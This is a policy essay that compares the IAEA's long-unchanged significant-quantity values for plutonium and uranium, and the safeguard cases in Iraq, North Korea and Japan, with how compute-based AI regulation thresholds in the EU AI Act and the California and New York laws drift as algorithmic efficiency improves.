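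These points make a good case for the agency's priorities in the mid-1990s, but they do not explain why it left the values alone once the reforms were in place. They also give less support to the 75 kg value for low-enriched uranium, because a secret enrichment plant needs uranium to enrich. Shea wrote that safeguards at enrichment plants should detect excess production of low-enriched uranium, since a state might enrich it further at a secret plant. A state could do the same with declared fuel, so checking declared uranium carefully also helps guard against secret enrichment.

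### What the agency changed instead

In June 1995 the agency divided its proposals into measures it believed it could carry out under existing agreements and measures that needed new legal authority. The Board took note of the agency's plan to start on the first group soon, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol for the second. A state that accepts the protocol must give the agency information about its nuclear research, about plants that have closed or never operated, and about the manufacture and import of certain equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places to resolve questions.

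The Additional Protocol partly compensates for a high SQ by reducing the risk that a state could secretly turn diverted material into a weapon. But it applies only in states that agree to it, and it does little to improve measurements of the material inside a declared plutonium plant. Shea expected the agency to reduce some of its existing inspections as the protocol gave it greater confidence.

The agency also tightened the small quantities protocol, which it had standardised in 1974 to simplify safeguards in states with little or no nuclear material. Despite its similar name, the protocol does not set the SQ values. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the Board decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. Each state had to accept the revision through an exchange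 of letters, and 15 states still had the old text in 2024. The IAEA (2025) has told its members that it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for states with the old text.

This shows that the Board could admit that a rule from the 1970s was too lax and tighten it, even though the change required each state's consent. Lowering the SQ would be legally simpler, so legal difficulty is not a convincing explanation for keeping it. It would probably be harder politically, because the revised protocol mainly affected states with very little to inspect, while a lower SQ would mean more work at some of the largest and most valuable plants in the world.

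More recently, the IAEA has been planning inspections for each state as a whole. Some members were wary of this and asked for clarification, and the agency then issued its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). By the end of 2019 it had such plans for 131 states, and the plans still use the significant quantities.

Cochran and Paine wanted one lower value for every state, because they thought the agency should assume that any bomb-maker has access to advanced technology. State-level planning could in principle allow different values, such as 4 kg of plutonium in a country with expert engineers and 8 kg elsewhere. But the agency would then have to rank its members by their ability to build a bomb, which a single value avoids. In 1995 Pakistan's governor on its board warned it against appearing to sort countries into "reliable"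 and "unreliable" ones, and the IAEA was still stressing non-discrimination when it reported on state-level planning in 2017.

### A convenient unit

The agency also uses the SQ as a common unit for adding up different materials. The IAEA (2020) reported that the 131 states with state-level plans held 97%, "by significant quantity", of the nuclear material under safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements. A total in tonnes would be much less informative, because a tonne of natural uranium would count as much as a tonne of plutonium.

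Changing the SQ for only some materials would disrupt these totals. Suppose a country holds 100 SQs of plutonium and 100 SQs of low-enriched uranium, so plutonium makes up half of its total. If the agency cut the plutonium SQ from 8 kg to 1 kg and left the uranium value unchanged, the same plutonium would count as 800 SQs, or 89% of the total. Anyone comparing figures from different years would have to know about the change.

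This problem is minor, because the agency could publish totals with both the old and the new values for a few years, as statistical offices do when they revise a price index. Neither Kyd nor Pellaud mentioned the problem in 1994, so the idea that convenience played a part is only a guess. The problem probably does more to discourage small corrections than to justify keeping a value twice as high as it should be.

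### The record since 2000

Outsiders have even less evidence for the period after 2000. The agency reissued the values in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries, but there seems to be no public paper from SAGSI or the Board since 2000 that argues for or against lowering them. SAGSI reports to the Director General, and the Board's papers on safeguards are marked "For official use only", although some have appeared on outside websites. Explanations of why the agency has kept the values for the past 25 years are therefore mostly inferences from what it said in the 1990s.

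The agency's annual safeguards reports have also become less informative about its performance. According to Heinonen (2017), a former head of the safeguards department, the report for 2000 showed how far the agency had met its quantity and timeliness goals, but later reports had less on this and more on activities and spending. Without such results, outsiders cannot tell how often the agency meets its goal at 8 kg of plutonium, or how many more plants would fall short at 4 kg.

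Recent critics have focused mostly on uranium enriched to just below 20% rather than on the plutonium value. Moore's December 2025 article is an exception, but he does not propose a new number. He wants the agency to keep evaluating the gap that the present values may leave, and to adjust them if the risk becomes too great. If Pellaud's account of repeated reviews is still accurate, the agency may already be doing something like this in private. Publishing one of those reviews would at least show whether its experts still think a newcomer needs 8 kg of plutonium, or whether they accept a lower figure but consider it too expensive to use.

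## Has keeping the old values done harm?

No state is known to have made a bomb from material that inspectors missed because the SQ was too high. Iraq came closest in 1990, when it planned to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors checked that fuel only about twice a year, possibly because the most accessible part of it was less than one SQ. Large amounts of plutonium went unaccounted for at two Japanese plants, but the 8 kg value was already low enough to justify action there.

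If a value is too high, a state could take enough material for a bomb without anyone noticing, because inspectors were looking for a bigger loss. Inspectors might also visit small stocks too rarely. Even if nobody diverts anything, governments might trust the agency's statement that nothing is missing too much.

### Iraq's reactor fuel

Iraq's highly enriched uranium was fuel for research reactors that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. Some of it was fresh and the rest had been irradiated. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1993), the fresh fuel contained 11.3 kg of uranium-235, which is 0.45 SQs.

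In 1983, the IAEA's timeliness goal was two to three weeks for fresh fuel, stricter than for irradiated fuel. Yet before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited Iraq only about twice a year. If the agency had counted the fresh fuel as a full SQ, it would have had good reason to visit much more often. The lower count is a plausible explanation for the schedule, but the agency does not seem to have confirmed it.

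Even halving the value to 12.5 kg would not have changed this, because the fresh fuel would still have been less than one SQ. At the 3 kg that Cochran and Paine later proposed, the same fuel would have been almost four SQs.

In mid-August 1990, shortly after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered the safeguarded fuel diverted to make a bomb within six months, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997). Albright drew on Iraqi documents, interviews and his own work with the inspectors. Iraq was several months behind schedule when Allied bombing stopped the project in January 1991. Albright thinks Iraq probably wouldn't have finished a device before that summer, or perhaps the end of the year.

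The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, cites an IAEA estimate that Iraq could have extracted about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for one "low-yield nuclear device". Even at 93% enrichment, 25 kg of uranium contains only 23.3 kg of uranium-235. The agency therefore thought slightly less than one SQ could be enough for Iraq's first bomb, though the difference is small for such a rough estimate.

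Albright's figures suggest that Iraq might have been able to build a weapon with less than one SQ. He writes that about a third of the machines planned for Iraq's first large enrichment plant could make enough uranium for roughly one weapon a year if they started with low-enriched uranium. Iraqi estimates put the whole plant's output with such feed at 40–50 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, so a third of the machines would make 13–17 kg, or 0.5–0.6 SQs. But Iraq never built a working bomb, so nobody knows how much its designers would have needed.

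If Iraq had removed the fuel at a random time between two visits six months apart, inspectors would have discovered the loss after three months on average, and after six at worst. With monthly visits, the average would have been two weeks. Because Iraq's work on the bomb was running late, inspectors might have discovered the loss before the bomb was ready even on the existing schedule, but probably much later than the agency's own goal required.

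An earlier warning might not have stopped Iraq. The IAEA had argued in 1983 that a sudden diversion was less likely than a slow one, because a state would expect inspectors to discover a sudden diversion at the next stocktaking. The prospect of discovery would not deter a government that expected a war within months. Iraq might also have refused to let the inspectors in. An early warning would still have been useful to the coalition, which, according to NTI, did not know about the project that its bombing disrupted.

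Iraq lost control of the fuel before it could make a bomb. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the 2003 war, quotes the finding that inspectors had "verified and fully accounted for" all the fuel Iraq had planned to divert. Lopez Lizana, Ouvrard and Takats report in *Nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the last of the spent fuel left the country in February 1994. Any harm the 25 kg value did in Iraq came from leaving the fuel less closely watched for years.

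### The secret programme

Most of Iraq's weapons work took place where inspectors never went, so a lower SQ would not have revealed it. Albright reports that Iraq tried at least five enrichment methods and spent more than $1 billion on them.

The secrecy also made the agency's public statements misleading. The IAEA wrote in 1983 that Iraq had been "abiding by its safeguards obligations" when Israel bombed its research centre in June 1981. By 1983, Iraq had already decided to enrich uranium in secret; Albright dates the decision to late 1981. In *Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Milhollin (1993) told the US Congress that the agency had consistently called Iraq's compliance "exemplary", and accepted that this was true of the places inspectors visited. The false assurance was a serious harm, but it came from the limit on where inspectors could go, which the agency later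 tried to address with the Additional Protocol.

Milhollin, a law professor who ran a research group on nuclear proliferation, also said that no country had yet made a bomb at a declared site. Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa had used sites the agency had no right to inspect. North Korea later made plutonium for weapons at Yongbyon, after expelling the inspectors who had worked there for years. None of these countries needed to hide a small diversion from an inspector.

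This is good evidence that undeclared plants were the larger problem, but declared material still mattered. By 1991 Iraq's main enrichment programme had produced about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and virtually no highly enriched uranium, so when the leadership wanted a bomb quickly, it had only the declared reactor fuel to turn to. That fuel was the greater danger in 1990, even though the secret plants posed more of a threat over the following decade.

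Lyman adds that the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol could not ensure that the agency would find every secret plant, which makes it more important to keep declared material from reaching one.

Iraq also secretly separated a little plutonium. The Federation of American Scientists describes three rounds of separation in a laboratory at the Tuwaitha research centre, using material irradiated in Iraq's Soviet-supplied reactor. The agency already inspected parts of the centre, so this is probably the clearest known case of small-scale misuse at an inspected site. But Iraq produced no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by any route. That is less than 1% of even the 1 kg that Cochran and Paine proposed as the SQ, so a lower value would hardly have helped to detect the work.

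### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, but did not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, includes the dispute among the events that led to the Additional Protocol.

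The declared amount was only about 1% of an SQ, but the agency still noticed that something was wrong because its inspectors compared the plutonium's composition with the history North Korea had given them. This kind of check does not depend on how many kilograms count as significant.

The SQ could also have done harm by making North Korea's stock seem less dangerous. Cochran and Paine point out that the public, journalists and policymakers use the IAEA's values to judge how many bombs a country could make. If North Korea had secretly separated a hypothetical 10 kg, that would have been enough for one bomb if each takes 8 kg, two at 4 or 5 kg, or ten at 1 kg. A government that used the IAEA's value might have prepared for one bomb when it should have prepared for two.

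However, governments do not seem to have relied on the IAEA's value. According to Cochran and Paine's own press release, official spokespeople had typically given 5–6 kg as the minimum for a simple plutonium bomb ever since the attack on Nagasaki. American intelligence agencies estimated in the 1990s that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The main uncertainty was how much plutonium the country had, which could have been anywhere from the declared 90 g to several kilograms. The choice between 4 and 8 kg per bomb mattered less, since it could change the estimate only by a factor of two.

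### The shortfalls at Tokai

Two plants at Tokai in Japan provide better evidence about plutonium accounting. One makes mixed-oxide fuel from plutonium and uranium. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed plutonium collecting in the sealed boxes where workers handled it. Kuperman and colleagues report that by 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg, or 8.6 SQs.

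PNC had instruments that could measure the plutonium from outside the boxes, with an uncertainty of about 15%. For 69 kg, that is roughly 10 kg, more than one SQ. Although all the plutonium was probably still in the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out at its usual 95% confidence level that someone had removed enough for a bomb. It asked PNC to cut the boxes open and measure the contents directly, and PNC refused.

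The dispute became public in 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, revealed the shortfall. PNC then agreed to shut the plant and clean it out. It spent $100 million removing the old boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure and eight years after the plant opened, PNC announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. The remaining amount could still have been more than one SQ.

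A lower SQ would have given the agency grounds to object sooner. If the MUF grew at a steady rate from 1988 to 1994, the 15% uncertainty would have passed 4 kg after just over two years and 8 kg after about four and a half. But PNC probably would not have acted two years earlier. It refused to open the boxes even when the uncertainty was larger than the present SQ, and agreed only after the dispute became public.

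Tokai also had 100–150 kg of plutonium in scrap, much of it too impure to measure well. Even with an average error of 10%, a loss from 150 kg of scrap would have to exceed six SQs before inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting it. In 1998 PNC's successor agreed to a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform and easier to measure. Lyman found no public account of how the programme ended.

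The other Tokai plant, which began operating in 1977, separates plutonium from spent fuel. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plutonium measured at the plant was 206 kg less than the estimated amount in the fuel sent there. The shortfall was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed, and averaged about 8 kg, or one SQ, a year.

A few months later, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It said 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal casings of the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium, another element. Lyman doubts that Japan could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste and casings is hard to measure and the fuel's original plutonium content was an estimate. The remaining 59 kg still equals more than seven SQs.

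There is no evidence that anyone diverted plutonium from either plant. Kuperman and colleagues, who strongly criticize safeguards at such plants, note that the IAEA has never accused Japan of blocking intrusive checks in order to divert material. Ordinary losses and measurement errors are a more likely explanation than diversion, given the difficulties at both plants.

But for years the agency could not show from the accounts alone that every bomb's worth of plutonium was still there. If governments believed it could, they had false assurance. Lowering the SQ to 4 kg would have made the gap more obvious, since the 69 kg at the fuel plant would have counted as 17 SQs instead of 8.6. It would not have made the instruments more accurate, and the agency had already failed to get a quick answer about a much larger shortfall.

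### Losses smaller than one SQ

Inspectors try to detect some losses smaller than one SQ. When they count reactor fuel, they aim to notice the loss of a single assembly, which at a typical research reactor holds less than 2% of an SQ, well below even the lower value Cochran and Paine proposed.

This goal would have suited the fuel in Iraq, but it did not determine how soon inspectors would come to count it. For reactor fuel, an SQ that is too high is therefore more likely to delay detection than to make inspectors miss a small loss during an inspection.

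The agency also follows up small discrepancies in bulk material. In 2011 its inspectors' measurements at a laboratory in Iran differed by 19.8 kg from what the operator had declared. The material was natural uranium metal and waste, for which one SQ is 10 t, so the difference was about 0.2% of an SQ. The agency kept asking about it, and Kuperman and colleagues report that it was still not fully settled in early 2013. Iran was under unusual scrutiny, so the agency might not pursue such a small amount as persistently elsewhere.

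### Diversions that nobody noticed

All these cases are seriously limited as evidence because a diversion that nobody detected would leave no public record. We know only about the cases that inspectors, defectors or campaigners brought to light. Iraq's plan to use its reactor fuel became known only after General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised its weapons programmes, defected in August 1995, five years after the leadership had ordered the plan.

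The absence of known diversions is fairly good evidence that none has occurred at stores of countable items, but it is weaker evidence for large plutonium plants, whose accounts would probably look much the same whether or not someone had taken 4 kg. In the earlier example of 1,000 cans, inspectors who planned for an SQ of 8 kg had a 68% chance of detecting a loss of 4 kg. If three states had each tried to take that much, the chance that all three escaped notice would be only about 3%. At a large reprocessing plant, where the annual accounts give about a 6% chance of an alarm, it would be about 83%.

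Accidents offer a partial way around this problem, because investigators can later find out how much material was actually out of place. In 2005 the operator of the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain discovered that a broken pipe had leaked about 190 kg of plutonium, almost 24 SQs, into another part of the building. The plant's accounting staff noticed the first sign about eight months after the leak began. Euratom, the European body that inspected the plant, shared the IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of one SQ within a month. Its inspectors missed a loss many times larger than that, so halving the SQ would not have helped them.

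The French fuel plant at Cadarache had the opposite problem. When it closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the equipment. By October 2009 cleaners had recovered 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission expected the total to reach 39 kg. On that figure, the estimate was about 31 kg too low, nearly four SQs, and the error became clear only when workers took the equipment apart. No plutonium was missing, but accounts with an error that large could not have ruled out a much smaller loss.

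Iraq is the country where a diversion that inspectors had missed would have been hardest to keep hidden. Inspectors had exceptional powers to search Iraq after its defeat in 1991, and after Kamel defected, Iraq gave them more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. They found a plan to divert the reactor fuel, but the fuel was still there. Nobody has searched a country with a large plutonium industry in the same way.

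## How do AI compute thresholds go out of date?

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models over time because developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. By one common estimate, the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, the threshold would allow models that would have needed 27 times as much computation when it was set. Higher estimates put that figure in the hundreds or thousands. But developers are also spending more on training, so more models cross the threshold each year, and France and Germany have pushed the European Union to raise its own. The EU has so far left it unchanged, as the IAEA has kept its significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kg.

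### What a compute threshold counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train an AI model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion such operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, about 1,000 of these chips would need a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. A real training run would take longer, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

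A developer can estimate the total before training begins. For most language models, a standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter for regulators. Compute is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning the developer's trade secrets. A compute threshold is also fairly hard to evade, because a developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model. A high threshold spares small companies and universities, which cannot afford such large training runs.

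Research on scaling laws has found that when similar models are trained with more compute, they predict text more accurately and usually improve at other tasks too. Compute is less closely tied to danger, so Heim and Koessler want the threshold to determine only which models regulators examine more closely. Tests of each model's capabilities would then help determine what precautions it needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds in general a compromise, because they draw a sharp line through risks that mostly vary continuously.

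### The thresholds in law

The table gives the best-known thresholds as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | European Commission | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model; larger companies must also publish a safety framework | Legislature, which a state department advises | In force |
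| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties close to California's | Legislature; a new state office can also make rules under the law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |

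The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer can then argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk when its training compute is below the threshold.

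The Commission can amend the number by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the law has given it. Article 51(3) directs it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. Pinsent Masons reads this as a legal duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and there is no timetable or formula. The version of *Article 51* on the Commission's website still gives 10^25. It was consolidated on 27 July 2026, the day the EU's first substantial amendment of the Act came into force. The Commission does not seem to have changed the number since.

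California's compute count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The National Law Review reports that California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend updates, but the Legislature would have to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill apparently offered a faster route for part of the law by letting the Attorney General redefine "large developer" from 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis.

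California's lawmakers anticipated that the threshold could eventually miss some dangerous models. *California SB 53* (2025) states that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that this might require another law.

New York has moved closer to California. Its amended law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (New York State Senate). The amendment also replaced a separate test for large developers, based on their compute spending, with California's $500 million revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the law (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That power does not necessarily include changing the 10^26 figure.

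The 2023 US executive order had the most demanding update requirements. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and then update them "as needed on a regular basis". Heim and Koessler thought this should mean checking the threshold at least every couple of months. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after President Biden signed it, so nobody found out whether regular updates would have worked.

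The EU set its threshold at 10^25 and the United States at 10^26, partly because the EU wanted to cover models that already existed while the United States was preparing for the next ones. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model officially reported above 10^25 and several more that outsiders estimated to be above it, including GPT-4. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. Since then, 10^26 has become the usual level for additional scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), partly because only a few companies can afford training runs that large.

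Britain has avoided the problem of an outdated compute threshold by not setting one. Its AI Security Institute instead tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this arrangement depends on the companies continuing to cooperate.

### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It rises as researchers find better ways to build and train models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example based on a threefold improvement each year. A model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024. (The exact result is 10,000 / 3², or about 1,100.)

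The speed of improvement is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. The lowest comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of how accurately language models predict text. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published a higher estimate of about 6, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50, based on standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, published an estimate of 16 to 60 for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model has reached.

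Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that researchers had not settled which measure of performance to use, or whether to apply it before or after a developer has refined the model. For example, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions better may raise its benchmark scores a lot, although the original model was no better at predicting text. An estimate based on benchmarks would then include a gain that one based on text prediction leaves out.

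Catch-up progress is probably also faster than progress at the frontier, because the later developer knows the goal is achievable and may be able to train on the earlier model's answers. The catch-up rate matters more for a threshold meant to hold capability constant, since that threshold has to cover the model that reaches a given level with the least compute. But a high catch-up rate on benchmarks may overstate the danger. Developers can tune small models to do well on popular tests, and these models may still be worse than the older, larger ones at unfamiliar work.

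### Three years of drift

If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed limit *L* allows as much capability as *L* × *g*^*t* did at the start. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the limit to *L* / *g*^*t*.

The table applies this to a limit of 10^25 FLOP over a period of three years, which is about the age of the EU's threshold. That threshold dates from 2023, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The fourth column shows how many A100 chips, running at full speed, could reach the lower limit in a year. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about 1,000.

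| Improvement per year | 10^25 FLOP does what once took | Limit that holds capability constant | A100 chips needed for a year | Time until the limit is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 3.7 × 10^23 | 38 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 4.6 × 10^22 | 5 | 15 months |
| 16 times | About 4,100 times as much | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1, for three months | 10 months |

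Even at the slowest of these rates, a regulator who wanted to keep the threshold at the same level of capability would soon have to oversee many more developers, since a university could buy or rent 38 chips. At the faster rates, the regulator would have to watch people with a handful of chips, or only one. *The Closing Window* warns that if this continues, compute-based governance will probably become infeasible at some point, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

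The last row is doubtful, however. GPT-4 was among the models that outsiders estimated to be just above the EU's limit. If the row is right, someone could now train a model of roughly that standard on one A100 in three months. At 60 times a year, the top of MIRI's range, it would take less than two days. No developer is known to have done anything close to this. The high rates may be accurate for particular skills or short periods, but they are a poor basis for setting a limit three years ahead.

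This uncertainty also makes it hard to lower a threshold automatically. If a law assumed a sixfold improvement each year and the true rate was threefold, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years. If the rates were reversed, it would be eight times too high. Over the full range that Ho and colleagues gave in 2025, the threshold could be off by anything from nothing to a factor of 125,000 after three years.

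The risk from a given level of capability can also change over time. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency improvement as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. If companies use AI to fix security flaws faster than criminals can exploit them, for example, a model that could do serious damage in 2023 may do less in 2026. The threshold could then fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise. But if attackers gained more than defenders, the threshold would have to fall faster, so the upper limit holds only if society adapts at least as well as it did before.

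### Capability that the count misses

A developer can also make a model more capable in ways that add little to its training compute.

Compute thresholds can miss models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its answers, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model may stay well below the threshold even if the larger one was far above it. According to JD Supra, New York's law as originally enacted also covered distilled models that had cost more than $5 million in compute. The EU addresses part of the problem by counting the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, although that may be only a small fraction of what it took to train the model that produced the data.

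Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them on good answers or teaching them to use tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If efficiency triples each year, that equals one and a half to nearly three years of progress.

They nevertheless recommend counting only the main run. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Many companies may also fine-tune the same model, which would make it impractical to keep a running total. California and the EU both count the additional training anyway. In California, adding 14% would change the result only for models whose main run used between about 8.8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A more serious problem is that neither method measures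 the gain in capability, which may be much larger than the added compute would suggest. Counting later training will matter more if developers use a much larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

None of these totals include the compute a model uses when it runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and picks the best. It can do even more as an "agent", with software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that capability is moving to this stage, while the existing thresholds apply only to training. He still considers them useful for a first selection of models. Each run costs money, so a person with a small model and little money can't necessarily match a large model. Cost is less of an obstacle for a government or a large criminal organisation.

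In 2024, Heim and Koessler doubted that improvements after training would let a model skip several generations, and expected the main training run to remain critical. Ansari is more pessimistic and writes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. The two views are partly compatible, because a bigger training run can still give a better model even if regulators can no longer use its size to judge how capable the finished product will be. But a threshold needs a fairly stable relationship between training compute and capability, so the more developers gain outside training, the less regulators can infer from a given number of FLOP.

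### The case for a higher threshold

Every cause of drift so far has been a reason to lower the threshold, but most of the political pressure in Europe has been to raise it.

Frontier training compute had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that rate, a developer whose largest run used 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 in about 20 months. As competitors follow, a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced. Heim and Koessler expected the EU's threshold to apply to a handful of models in mid-2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months.

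Cheaper hardware also lets more companies afford 10^25 FLOP, though it doesn't change what a developer can achieve with that much compute. Article 51 lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for updating the threshold, but Heim and Koessler suspect its inclusion may be a misunderstanding. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to keep the number of regulated companies manageable, but if the aim is to control risk, raising it to exclude the developers who newly exceed it means accepting more risk.

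Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, which puts that capability within reach of less wealthy developers. A threshold lowered to keep covering it would subject more of these developers to rules written for the largest companies, and the regulator would have to supervise them all. Heim and Koessler therefore see algorithmic progress as a possible argument for raising the threshold as well as for lowering it.

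Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher limit to ease the burden on local companies. In a document obtained by MLex, a regulatory news service, the French government asked for an urgent review. Some experts also wanted a revision, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who favoured letting developers rebut the classification. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

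The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. The EU's July amendment delayed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

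The best argument for a higher threshold is experience with existing models. People have used GPT-4 and similar models since 2023. If regulators conclude from this that such models pose little systemic risk, they could reasonably stop applying the strictest rules to them. Heim and Koessler expected a precautionary threshold to rise in this way as understanding improved.

But three years of experience with GPT-4 is evidence about models of its capability, not about all models trained with the same number of operations. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a model trained on 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would be as capable as one trained on 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2023, when no developer had reported a model above 10^26. The experience with GPT-4 doesn't show that this newer model is safe. If the EU raised its limit to 10^26, the largest exempt models would be as capable as models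 trained on 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, which is 270 times the original limit. That might still be acceptable, but regulators would need evidence from tests of recent models.

### A fixed capability or the frontier?

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on what lawmakers want it to cover. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold should follow the compute needed for that ability, since a model that has it is still dangerous after larger companies build more capable ones. If they mainly want to examine new models whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold should follow the compute used to train the most advanced models.

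The two aims soon require very different numbers. If a threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and efficiency triples each year, a threshold that follows capability falls to 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. If training runs also grow fourfold each year, a threshold that follows the frontier rises to 6.4 × 10^26 over the same period, about 1,700 times higher. A regulator who leaves the number at 10^25 serves neither aim well, because it misses newer models with the original capability and includes older designs far behind the frontier.

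EU law contains elements of both. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target, because lawmakers would have given a date if they had meant the best models at a fixed time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports their reading, since it says updates help the threshold keep singling out the most advanced models. But Recital 111 of the Act calls for thresholds that strongly predict a model's capabilities and systemic risk. A threshold that follows the frontier meets that test only if the models behind the frontier are safe enough to leave out.

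A law could make the threshold rise automatically with the largest model trained so far. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at that model's training compute, or a tenth of that. If the largest run had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the second option would set the limit at 5 × 10^25. Regulators would not need to estimate algorithmic efficiency, but they would need reliable figures for the largest runs, and one company's unusually large model could exempt many other models from the rules. A developer might also start training a model above the limit and finish below it because a competitor had trained a larger one in the meantime.

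Those who want to prevent dangerous capabilities need to lower the threshold over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which advocates a way to pause AI development worldwide, predicts that innovation will make any fixed threshold outdated and recommends that regulators be able to revise it quickly. Raising the threshold to keep pace with the largest companies would defeat the purpose of a pause.

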